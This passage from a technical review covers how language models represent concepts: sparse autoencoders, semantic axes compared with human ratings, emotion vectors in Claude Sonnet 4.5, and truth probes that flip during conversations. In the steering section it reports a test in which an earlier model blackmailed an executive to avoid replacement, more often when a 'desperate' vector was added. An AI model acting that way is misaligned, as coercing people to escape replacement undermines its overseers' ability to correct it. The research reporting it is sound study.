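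Newer types of autoencoder did worse on an overall score that combines how often matching meanings share a feature with how often a shared feature indicates matching meanings. Their designers aimed for smaller reconstruction errors with fewer active features, but progress on those goals does not guarantee features that follow word senses.

### What the features leave out

Even a good dictionary reproduces only part of each vector. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that three standard kinds of sparse autoencoder explained 60–79% of the variance in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, depending on the kind and the type of text. The remaining 21–40% may include concepts too rare to get their own direction, as well as structure that no sparse sum can capture. Claiming that the model's vector *is* a sum of these features ignores this remainder.

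The features may also reveal little about what the model has learned. Researchers often score features automatically by having a language model write a description of a feature from texts that activate it, then testing how well the description predicts where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that such scores don't separate trained models from models with random weights. A random model has learned no concepts, but its vectors still depend on which words are in the text. A feature that is active at every "bank" would be easy to describe in either model, so a clear description is weak evidence that training produced the feature.

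### Concepts that need more than one direction

Sparse autoencoders normally give each feature a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) used them to search for features that need more than one direction. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months likewise. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes four days after Friday.

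A rotation by a seventh of a full turn can represent "one day later" for every day of the week, but adding a fixed vector cannot. Adding such a vector v seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and v = 0. For the same reason, no fixed vector can turn every word into its opposite.

A defender of linear representations can reply that a circle still lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. Every day is a weighted sum of the same two directions:

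day = cos(θ) d₁ + sin(θ) d₂

The directions are fixed, and only the weights change. Engels and colleagues themselves extend the superposition hypothesis to multidimensional features instead of abandoning it. This reply preserves the claim that activations are sums, but not the claim that each direction in the sum stands for a concept, because moving along d₁ does not increase or decrease any nameable quantity. Adding concepts also gives strange results. For example, the sum of Monday and Wednesday on such a circle is about 1.25 times Tuesday.

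*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular picture. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how likely each of the two days was, and compared the model's vector at the full stop with a ring fitted to the weekdays. Such prompts can test whether positions between the days on the ring mean anything. If the week were a continuous scale, the vector for a flight equally likely on Monday and Wednesday might lie on the ring at Tuesday's position. A simple average of the two days' vectors would point the same way but lie only 62% as far from the centre. If the days are better described as separate spokes, each could have its own direction after all, although the directions would not be independent.

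Other shapes are harder to fit into the hypothesis. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists spirals for numbers in several language models, and nested shells for a token's position in an older type of network. If distance from the centre encodes the information, as the shells suggest, no linear probe can read it directly, because the probe gives opposite scores to opposite points on the same shell.

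A word made of several tokens can also need more than one vector. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) represents such a word as an ordered list of its tokens' output vectors. In Gemma 2, the tokens "ad" and "mit" form the English "admit" in one order and the Spanish "mitad" ("half") in the other, so the sum of their vectors can't distinguish the two words. This is a problem for fixed vectors, but the contextual representation at the second token may already cover the whole word, as with "li" and "mit".

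### Features that depend on earlier words

Lubana and colleagues object to a different assumption. The training objective of a sparse autoencoder adds up a separate penalty for each token, and nothing in it connects one token to the next. They show that this amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are independent:

P(f₁, …, f_T) = P(f₁) × … × P(f_T)

The topics of nearby tokens are not independent, since a story about a river is likely to stay about a river for several sentences. In two language models, combining the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector. The number of dimensions over which the vectors vary also grew as the text went on, whereas the autoencoder's assumptions imply that the number of active features stays about the same. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the autoencoder can use too few features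 at once to capture the local shape of the data, it must assign different sets of features to nearby activations. A ring of weekdays, for example, could break into arcs, each with its own feature. They see this as a possible cause of feature splitting.

Their alternative splits each vector into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from the earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes what is new. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, they grouped the words by the similarity of their codes. The groups from standard autoencoders matched the wrong reading, with "old man" as a phrase, while those from the predictable part matched the correct one. In stories, the predictable part grouped words by event, while standard autoencoders mostly grouped repeated words such as "and".

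The evidence on grammar is still indirect. In a larger test with 50 such sentences, Lubana and colleagues replaced the ambiguous subject, as in "The sailors man the boat", and found that the similarities between subject, verb and object stayed the same in the predictable part. This does not establish that the model had parsed the sentences correctly. The new method also explains hardly any more variance than the best standard autoencoder (73% against 72% on stories, and the same on web text and code).

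Both parts still use one fixed dictionary, so the argument counts against treating each token's weights as independent and sparse. It does not rule out that context changes only the weights. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless suspect that features are better described as curved shapes that change over time than as isolated directions.

### Directions that differ between subjects

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for shifting directions. It studies how four models represent membership, such as Tokyo being part of Japan or a dolphin being a mammal, in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, the researchers estimated a linear map from the member's vector to the group's vector at a later layer, then inverted the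 map to get a direction for each group, such as "part of Japan".

These directions identified the correct group 74–84% of the time, depending on the model, and less than 2% of the time when the researchers shuffled the groups. But the information was in a different small subspace for each domain. Concepts had a similar arrangement in each subspace, so the models seem to repeat one pattern in several places. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal coordinate system for hierarchies.

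A direction that represents membership among places may therefore be useless among animals, even though the relation looks much the same. But the two domains differ in their words as well as their context, and being part of a country is not quite the same relation as being a kind of animal. Fixed directions could still explain the result if the model represents these as separate concepts. To rule this out, an experiment would have to keep the word and the concept the same and change only the surrounding text.

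## Comparing concept directions with human ratings of words

A set of directions can reproduce a model's vectors without matching any concept people use, so human judgments provide an independent check. If a model has a direction for danger, words further along it should name things people consider more dangerous.

### The semantic differential

The psychologist's version of this idea is older than word vectors. Osgood (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, asked 100 students to rate 20 concepts, such as "lady", "sin" and "tornado", on 50 scales with seven steps each. On the scale from rough to smooth, for example, the steps ran from "extremely rough" through neutral to "extremely smooth". He then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together, and found three main factors:

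- Evaluation (good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly), with 34% of the total variance
- Potency (strong–weak, large–small, heavy–light), with 8%
- Activity (fast–slow, active–passive), with 6%

This method is called the semantic differential, and its factors roughly match valence, dominance and arousal. In this study, the factors accounted for just under half of the variance. Some of the rest was random error, but Osgood thought some also came from further factors.

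Evaluation may dominate partly because of how Osgood chose the scales. He took most of them from the adjectives that students gave most often in response to common nouns, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were evaluative. In a second study, 40 students decided which ends of the same scales go together (for example, whether "sharp" goes with "relaxed" or "tense") without rating any concept. The evaluation factor was almost the same as in the first study, with a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.68 for activity and 0.45 for potency.

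### Projecting a word onto an axis

Osgood treated a concept as a point in this space and defined a person's attitude to it as the point's projection onto the evaluation dimension. The same operation works on word vectors. A semantic axis is the difference between the vectors of two opposites, such as a = big − small, and a word's score on it is

score(w) = (w · a) / |a|

Suppose "small" is (6, −1) and "big" is (9, 3). The size axis is then (3, 4), which has length 5. If "safe" is (8, 1) and "dangerous" is (4, 4), the danger axis is (−4, 3), which also has length 5.

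| Animal | Vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| dolphin | (6, 3) | 6 | −3 |
| alligator | (2, 6) | 6 | 2 |

The dolphin and the alligator are equal in size but differ in danger, and a single cosine similarity between the two words could not show this. To measure size, we need to subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "big", because the vector for "big" also contains whatever it shares with "small". If we project onto "big" alone, the dolphin scores 6.6 and the alligator 3.8.

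Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, made a strong early case for this method. They used GloVe vectors and defined each end of a scale with three words, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", then averaged the nine differences between words at opposite ends. They compared the resulting scores with people's ratings in 52 tests, each pairing a category with a property, such as animals with size or sports with danger.

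The median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and it fell to 0.06 when the researchers used only one end of each scale. The method worked best for first names and gender (0.94). It failed for cities and cost (−0.15) and for whether people in a profession work indoors or outdoors (−0.12). Disagreement among the raters does not explain most of these failures, since the average ratings were highly reliable. A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, don't explain the successes. In the 32 tests with significant results, the median correlation was 0.61, and it was still 0.47 after the researchers removed the ten most extreme items from each.

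GloVe gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Grand and colleagues describe the scores as context-dependent in a different sense, because the researcher's choice of axis determines which similarities count.

### Thirty-two axes inside a language model

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The human data came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, who rated 360 words. The analysis used 32 scales, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale. The vectors came from the models in three steps:

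1. Give the model four short prompts about a word, such as "Tell me about army", and average its vectors over all tokens and prompts.
2. Do the same for ten pairs of opposites per scale, such as good–bad and great–terrible, and average the ten differences to get the axis.
3. Project each of the 360 words onto each of the 32 axes.

The correlation between projections and average ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale, and was slightly higher in the smaller model. The angles between the axes also matched the survey. For example, if people tend to rate the same words as both soft and kind, the soft–hard and kind–cruel axes tend to have a high cosine similarity.

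Three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the projections. The projections depend partly on which words the survey included, so Kozlowski and Boutyline also analysed the axes themselves. The first three components of the axes accounted for over 45% of the variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if all the axes were at right angles. The first component corresponded to evaluation in both the models and the survey. The second and third did not match individually, but the three together covered a similar space.

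An earlier study by the same group, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), used the same survey but with the models' token embeddings.

| | Token embeddings | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | Llama 3, 3 and 70 billion parameters |
| Words and axes | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
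| Variance of projections in three components | 40–55% | over 70% |

Much of the structure is therefore present before the model processes any context. The studies used different models, so the higher figures for the middle layers don't prove that the layers in between add to that structure.

These correlations are weaker evidence for 32 separate concept directions than they seem. Suppose ratings of kindness correlate at 0.9 with ratings of goodness, and an axis correlates at 0.8 with the goodness ratings but contains nothing specific to kindness. The axis would still correlate with the kindness ratings at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A stricter test would check whether the kind–cruel axis predicts the part of the kindness ratings that the goodness ratings do not.

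Using a semantic axis to score text also assumes that neutral items lie between the two poles. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with whole sentences from Facebook posts, literature and a mixed collection of letters, news and other texts. Each axis was the average vector of positive sentences minus the average vector of negative ones. Positions along an axis correlated with human ratings at 0.66 to 0.70 when the axis and the sentences came from the same collection, and only slightly lower, at 0.64 to 0.67, when they came from different ones. But the neutral sentences lay off to one side of the line between the poles, so the data formed a curve, and projecting sentences onto the axis discards this sideways difference.

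### Steering one concept moves others

If two axes are not at right angles, moving a word along one also changes its score on the other. A step of length s along the first changes the score on the second by s times the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if the cosine between the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes is 0.4, moving a word 5 units towards "beautiful" also moves it 2 units towards "soft".

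This is true of any vectors, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change accordingly. To test whether they do, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models whether they associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or with "hard". While the model ran, they added another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to its vectors at the word "piano". The added vector was a third as long as the original. They did not change the vector at the final token, so the addition could affect the answer only if the model used its altered representation of "piano".

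The answers did shift, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two axes. This spillover was about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the intended scale, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general, not that its concepts are more independent. Steering the token embeddings had produced the same pattern. In the smallest Gemma model, steering along one axis shifted answers on the most closely aligned axes by about 10 percentage points.

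The geometry may not be the only cause of the spillover. A person who learns that a piano is beautiful might also guess that it sounds soft, and the model's later layers could make the same inference. Because the cosines track human associations, both explanations predict roughly the same spillover.

In either case, subtracting a concept direction usually removes more than one concept. Park and colleagues' causal inner product is meant to avoid this by putting separable concepts at right angles. But when Kozlowski and colleagues applied the corresponding transformation to the token embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between axes is part of the meaning, not noise. If so, making "beautiful" independent of "soft" and "kind" also makes it less like the concept people have.

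### Separating what a word picks out from the attitude it carries

Loaded words are a harder case because the aim is to remove the attitude and keep everything else. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax, but its opponents prefer the second name. In modern usage, the two terms have the same denotation (what they pick out) but different connotations (the attitudes and associations they carry). For John Stuart Mill, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains, the connotation of "dog" was the set of properties that dogs have, with no attitude involved.

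Psychologists tried long ago to separate descriptive from affective meaning in human ratings. Tzeng, in *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces*, analysed ratings of personalities and found four interpretable descriptive dimensions at right angles to the affective dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity.

Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, attempted the split with word2vec vectors, which they had trained on speeches in the US Congress and on partisan news. They treated the speaker's party, or the political leaning of the news outlet, as the connotation. For the speeches, they treated the bill or the policy topic under debate as the denotation. The method gives every word two new vectors and trains them together:

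1. For the denotation vectors, one probe tries to predict the bill or topic and another tries to predict the party. Training rewards vectors that help the first probe and reduce the second to guessing.
2. For the connotation vectors, the roles of the two probes are reversed.
3. A third network has to reconstruct the original vector from the two new ones, so that together they keep the whole meaning.

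In two more versions, one for each collection of texts, the researchers used no labels for denotation. Instead, they kept word2vec's usual task of predicting nearby words and assumed that whatever the party label didn't explain was denotation.

If the split works, the two terms in a pair should become more similar in the denotation space and less similar in the connotation space. The table gives the change in cosine similarity for two pairs.

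| Version | "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens": denotation | Connotation | "Estate tax" and "death tax": denotation | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, bill labels | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.76 |
| Speeches, topic labels | −0.09 | +0.14 | +0.08 | −0.84 |
| Speeches, no labels | +0.03 | −1.28 | 0.00 | −0.98 |
| News, no labels | +0.01 | −0.20 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

The method worked for the two names for the tax, but "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" moved the wrong way in both spaces in one version. Across all the pairs and versions, 29 of 34 changes in the connotation space went in the right direction, but only 23 of 34 did in the denotation space. Some of the failures may be due to the choice of pairs. For example, one pair is "waterboarding" and "interrogation", but most interrogations don't involve waterboarding, so a good denotation space should keep the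 two apart.

Some partisan information also remained. For strongly partisan words in the version with topic labels, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours from the same party fell from 76% to 59% in the denotation space. It fell only to 65% with bill labels and stayed at 71% with unlabelled speeches.

The denotation vectors also seem to have lost much of the information about what words refer to, though the evidence comes from only ten queries to a news search engine. Using these vectors made the mix of left- and right-leaning results more even, but the share of relevant articles in the top ten fell from 78% to 37%. The share was 64% with the connotation vectors, which were supposed to contain only the partisan part of a word's meaning.

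When Webson and colleagues trained the vectors against a probe with only one layer, a probe with four layers could still predict the label as accurately as from the original vectors. Removing the information that a linear probe can find therefore does not guarantee that the concept is gone. Their method also trains a separate pair of vectors for each word, so even a perfect split would not show that connotation is a single direction that we could subtract from every word.

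There seems to be no direct successor that makes the same split in the contextual representations of current models. The nearest recent work concerns emotion. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised in 2026) reports that in two studies from 2026, changing a model's emotion representations altered the emotion in its text but not the content. Changing the emotion in a text this way is easier than neutralising a single word. For a word such as "cruel", philosophers dispute whether there is a neutral description to recover.

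### Emotion concepts with sharper edges

Average ratings can match even if a model and a person use a concept quite differently, so *Too Categorical to be Human* compares how much the ratings vary. In the study, 72 people and eight language models rated 270 everyday scenarios on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the scenario was and how much effort it required. Each scenario named one of 15 emotions ("Imagine that you recently… and you felt guilt"). The ratings for one emotion form a cloud of points, with one point per scenario.

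In every model, the ratings for each emotion formed a tighter cloud, further from the other emotions, than they did in people. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models and 0.26 for people, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Ratings from different models were also more alike than ratings from different groups of people.

Some of the spread in the human ratings must be noise, since each scenario had fewer than four human ratings per scale, but the study reports that its results hold after controlling for this. They also held when the prompt did not name the emotion or when it gave the model a nationality. Giving a model a personality, such as a neurotic one, widened the spread of its ratings, but the personalities with the largest effect also made the ratings less like those of people in general.

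"Guilt" contributes nearly the same thing in every scenario for these models, as a fixed concept direction would, whereas its contribution varies more for people. But the study measured only answers, so it does not establish that the models have such a direction.

Models may react too little to other details as well. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording a set of scenarios to change their meaning shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average. GPT-4's ratings shifted by 0.42, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama, shifted by 1.25, the most of the four models tested. All four are now old, and newer models may react differently. But the most recent models in the emotion study, which are much newer, had some of the tightest clouds.

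### What average ratings hide

Most of the studies above compare vectors with average ratings. Suppose that half of the respondents rate "hunting" 1 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 7 (good), and the other half rate it 7. The average is 4, the same as for a word that everyone rates 4. A projection that puts "hunting" in the middle would match the average perfectly, even though no respondent rated the word as neutral.

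Such disagreement is probably common. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used ratings of similarity and properties to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty meanings in the population. They also reported that people tend to believe wrongly that others share their meanings. Analyses of average ratings can also exclude the most disputed concepts. Kozlowski and colleagues left out the liberal–conservative scale because its ratings varied too much for a reliable average. That scale is close to what Webson and colleagues meant by connotation, so the good results on the other scales may not extend to politically loaded words.

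People also rated the words in isolation, without a speaker or a situation. A senator who says "illegal aliens" and a journalist who quotes the phrase to criticise it use the same words but express different attitudes. Kozlowski and Boutyline used contextual representations, but they averaged them over prompts that are only questions about the word, so their vectors capture little of how its connotation changes in use.

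The axes themselves may change with the topic. Osgood found that the good–bad scale could line up with different factors, including potency, depending on the concepts people were judging. Strength is good in a rope, for example, but often bad in a smell. If the same happens inside language models, the angle between good–bad and strong–weak depends on the topic, and an axis built from isolated words is only an average over topics. Kozlowski and colleagues leave open how the preceding text might change the relations between axes.

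## Experiments that keep the words and change the context

To test how context affects a concept direction, researchers can keep the wording nearly constant and change the situation it describes. They then measure the direction's reading, which is the dot product of the direction with the model's vector at some token. If the direction represents a concept rather than particular words, its reading should change with the meaning.

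### Why the wording has to stay the same

Looser tests are easy to pass, since a probe for grief may pass them by detecting only words such as "grief". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares such a probe to a depression test that works only for patients who say they are depressed, and recommends testing probes on text that conveys an emotion without using emotion words.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that a story's vocabulary can indicate a character's emotion even when the text never names it. The test used 709 stories in which a character feels one of 12 emotions. Barenholtz averaged the fixed vectors of each story's words, taken from word2vec, GloVe or a similar method called fastText. This average ignores word order and all effects of context. Directions built from the averages still assigned 41–51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with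 about 8% for random guessing. Stories about grief share other words, perhaps "funeral" and "tears", even if none of them contains "grief".

When the wording is nearly constant, averages of fixed vectors can't account for the effect of context. In a sentence of 20 tokens, replacing a "1" with an "8" changes the average by a twentieth of the difference between the two digits' vectors. This change is the same whether the number counts milligrams of a drug or steps on a walk. If the reading along a concept direction rises for the drug but not for the walk, the model must have used the context.

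Matched pairs can still differ in unintended ways. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) pairs each emotional scene with a neutral one, but warns that its scenes of admiration may be more engaging than their neutral versions.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensive experiments of this kind come from the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built a vector for each of 171 emotions in four steps:

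1. Have the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, without using the emotion word or its synonyms. This gives 205,200 stories.
2. Run the stories through the model and average its vectors within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average the results for each emotion and subtract the mean across all the emotions.
4. Remove the directions that account for half of the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues.

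If mₑ is the average for emotion e, the third step gives

vₑ = mₑ − (1/171) Σ mⱼ, for all 171 emotions j

Suppose there were only three emotions, with the averages (9, 3) for "happy", (9, −2) for "sad" and (9, −1) for "afraid". Their mean is (9, 0), and subtracting it gives the emotion vectors (0, 3), (0, −2) and (0, −1). This removes the 9, which could stand for the style of short fiction. It should also remove the effect of topic, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics.

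Situations that mostly occur with one emotion don't cancel out of that emotion's vector. "Bankrupt" is among the five tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most, which suggests that the vector represents money trouble as well as the feeling. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the emotion vectors may be only a proxy for the model's representation of the situation.

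The geometry of the vectors resembles that of human emotions. Their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, accounts for about a quarter of their variance, and the second for about 15%. For the 45 emotions that people also rated in an older study, positions on the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions on the second with arousal at 0.66. Like ratings of isolated words, these correlations reveal little about context. Sofroniew and colleagues call the geometry unsurprising and expect a simple embedding model to show something similar.

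### The same words in different situations

The context tests are more informative. In most of them, readings depended on the current word in early layers and on the situation in later layers.

In one test, a user says that they feel great because a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version, which is safe, and 8,000 mg in the other, which is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector has a higher reading for the larger dose, though the user sounds equally cheerful in both. The model must have combined the number with the drug and the unit to produce this difference.

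The difference peaks at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. A reading there may reflect the model's upcoming reply more than the meaning of the user's message. In a separate test with eight prompts, readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. In the Tylenol test, however, the later layers also show some of the difference at the user's words.

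To test negation, Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements in which a user says they are feeling an emotion with statements in which the user says they are *not* feeling it. At the emotion word, the early layers give similar readings for both. By the late layers, the reading is close to zero for the negated statement but still strongly positive for the other. The paper is less clear about where the correction begins. A figure caption places it in the middle to late layers, but the main text says that early layers already separate the two statements at "now", the last word of each.

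A fixed vector for "not" would have trouble producing this result, just as no fixed vector can turn every word into its opposite. If adding it lowered the "happy" reading from 5 for "happy" to 0 for "not happy", it would also lower that reading from 0 for "sad" to −5 for "not sad", wrongly making "not sad" less happy than "sad". Changing the weight of the emotion's direction, as Hewitt and colleagues suggested for negation, avoids this problem.

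The third test keeps a whole sentence the same and changes what comes before it. A user says that their ten-year marriage has been going through either a good or a hard time, then describes a big anniversary party with close friends and live music. At "good" or "hard", the "happy" reading differs most in the early layers. In the sentence about the party, the early layers show almost no difference, but the reading in the late layers is still higher when the marriage is going well. This late-layer difference peaks at "throwing" and continues at a lower level through the rest of the sentence.

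As with "bank" after "steep" or "closed", the difference may come from information copied from the earlier text rather than from a change in what "party" itself contributes. This test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The last test uses 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. At a word such as "her", the early layers show little of either emotion. In later layers, the reading rises for the emotion of the person "her" refers to and stays low for the other person's. A plain sum of the two emotions couldn't do this because it doesn't record who feels which emotion, which is the problem that filler-role binding addresses. The model may find the emotion by order of mention rather than by person, since Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that several open models locate a stated fact by its order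 of mention and not by the name in the question.

These tests fit the idea that directions stay fixed while context changes their weights, because the same emotion vectors gave sensible readings in very different sentences. But the evidence is narrow, since the Tylenol and party results each come from a single prompt that the researchers wrote for the purpose.

### Whose emotion the vectors represent

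Other results make it less plausible that each emotion has a single direction. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which two people feel different emotions, then computed separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the listener's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, so a "happy" vector taken from speakers would be almost no help in detecting whether the listener is happy.

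The similarities between emotions were nearly the same in both sets, much as Sakata and colleagues found one pattern repeated in several subspaces for hierarchies. The vector for the speaker's emotion was also about the same whether the speaker was the user, the assistant, "Person 1" or "Person 2", so the sets were not tied to particular characters. If "the speaker's happiness" and "the other person's happiness" are treated as two concepts, each can keep a fixed direction, but "happy" no longer has one direction that works wherever the word applies.

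People's emotions last, so someone who has just had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. But the emotion vectors seem to follow whichever emotion is most useful for predicting the next words. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore searched for a direction that represents a character's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a probe for 15 emotions on dialogues in which the character expresses their emotion, hides it or talks about something unrelated.

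| What the character does | Accuracy (chance: 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these scores, the probe failed on ordinary documents. Its readings there were very low, and even the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if the model represents a lasting emotion at all, it probably either does so nonlinearly or stores the information at earlier tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed.

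Steering with the ordinary emotion vector for "blissful" at the words for an activity made the model prefer that activity more, while steering with "hostile" made it prefer the activity less. In another scenario, an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero.

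### Repeating the study in open models

The geometry largely holds up in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's method with Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had not been trained as a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because its axis appeared only in later layers and with all 171 emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation for arousal fell to 0.43.

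In the model's token embeddings, the correlation was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so most of the arousal structure develops in later layers.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis with two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The highest correlations for valence were 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal depended on which model had written the stories, with correlations of up to 0.45 for stories by Gemma and at most 0.21 for stories by Apertus. The results by layer also differed. In Apertus the valence axis appeared only halfway through the network, but in Gemma it was strongest in early layers and then mostly disappeared. Any rule about what early and late layers do may therefore not carry over from Claude.

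Hollowell also found that the emotion vectors reliably identified emotional passages, but their readings at single tokens were poor at locating the emotion within them. In a large collection of ordinary documents, 53% of the vectors had their highest reading at a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The figure for random directions was 66%, so the emotion vectors did somewhat better than chance. Among 148 high-scoring documents that contained the relevant emotion word, the highest reading fell on that word in only nine.

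This is another reason to be cautious about the party test, where the exact token matters. Neither replication repeated the context tests, so the evidence that these emotion vectors follow the situation still comes from one model.

### Facts that change sides during a conversation

A concept such as truth should depend less on context than an emotion does. Whether sound travels through a vacuum doesn't depend on what two people have been discussing. In the Google DeepMind study *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true from false answers, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

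They gave the model yes/no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a linear probe on the model's vectors at the answer. If φ is the probe's score, the margin over a set of questions q is

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

For example, if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 after the question about sound in a vacuum, the question adds 5 to the margin. If an earlier conversation swaps the two scores, the same question and answers add −5. A negative margin therefore means the probe scores false answers higher overall than true ones.

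The first test was a short prompt in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the margin for held-out science questions was negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B.

The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To distinguish truth from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe that also had to identify true answers on opposite day. They used this probe for the remaining tests of truth.

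They then replayed a published conversation about consciousness, originally with a different model, as if Gemma had written the replies. Afterwards, the margin for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" was negative. (Qualia are subjective experiences, and the study counts "No" as the factual answer.) A conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god had the same effect on questions about that topic. In both cases, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

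| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The flip also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies in a similar conversation about consciousness. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. At the end of the chakras conversation, asking the model to review its replies for problems moved the readings partway back.

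Fiction had a much weaker effect. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious, but still far less than after the conversations, even though the character had the same name as the model. The flip was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

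Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction, taken from the token before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier text, but less likely after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was roughly the same as with no earlier text.

### Did the direction change its meaning?

The answers about general facts did not flip, which is evidence against explaining the other flips by a change in the direction's meaning from "true" at the start of the conversation to "false" at the end. If the direction had reversed its meaning for the whole conversation, the answers about sound in a vacuum should have changed sides along with the answers about chakras.

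The other explanation is that the direction might have represented what the current speaker believes all along, rather than what is true. The two usually coincide when the model has no special role. Someone who plays along with opposite day still believes the usual facts, so a probe trained to handle that game could have learned to track belief. A character who thinks it is a god believes odd things about chakras but has no reason to hold unusual beliefs about sound. The author of a science-fiction story does not believe the story, and two sides of an argument believe different things.

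This account resembles the one Lampinen and colleagues prefer, in which the readings change because the model is playing a role. It explains almost all the probe results with one fixed concept, but it is an interpretation made after the results were known. A proper test would need new situations in which truth, the speaker's belief and the expected answer all differ, such as a character who lies about a mistaken belief.

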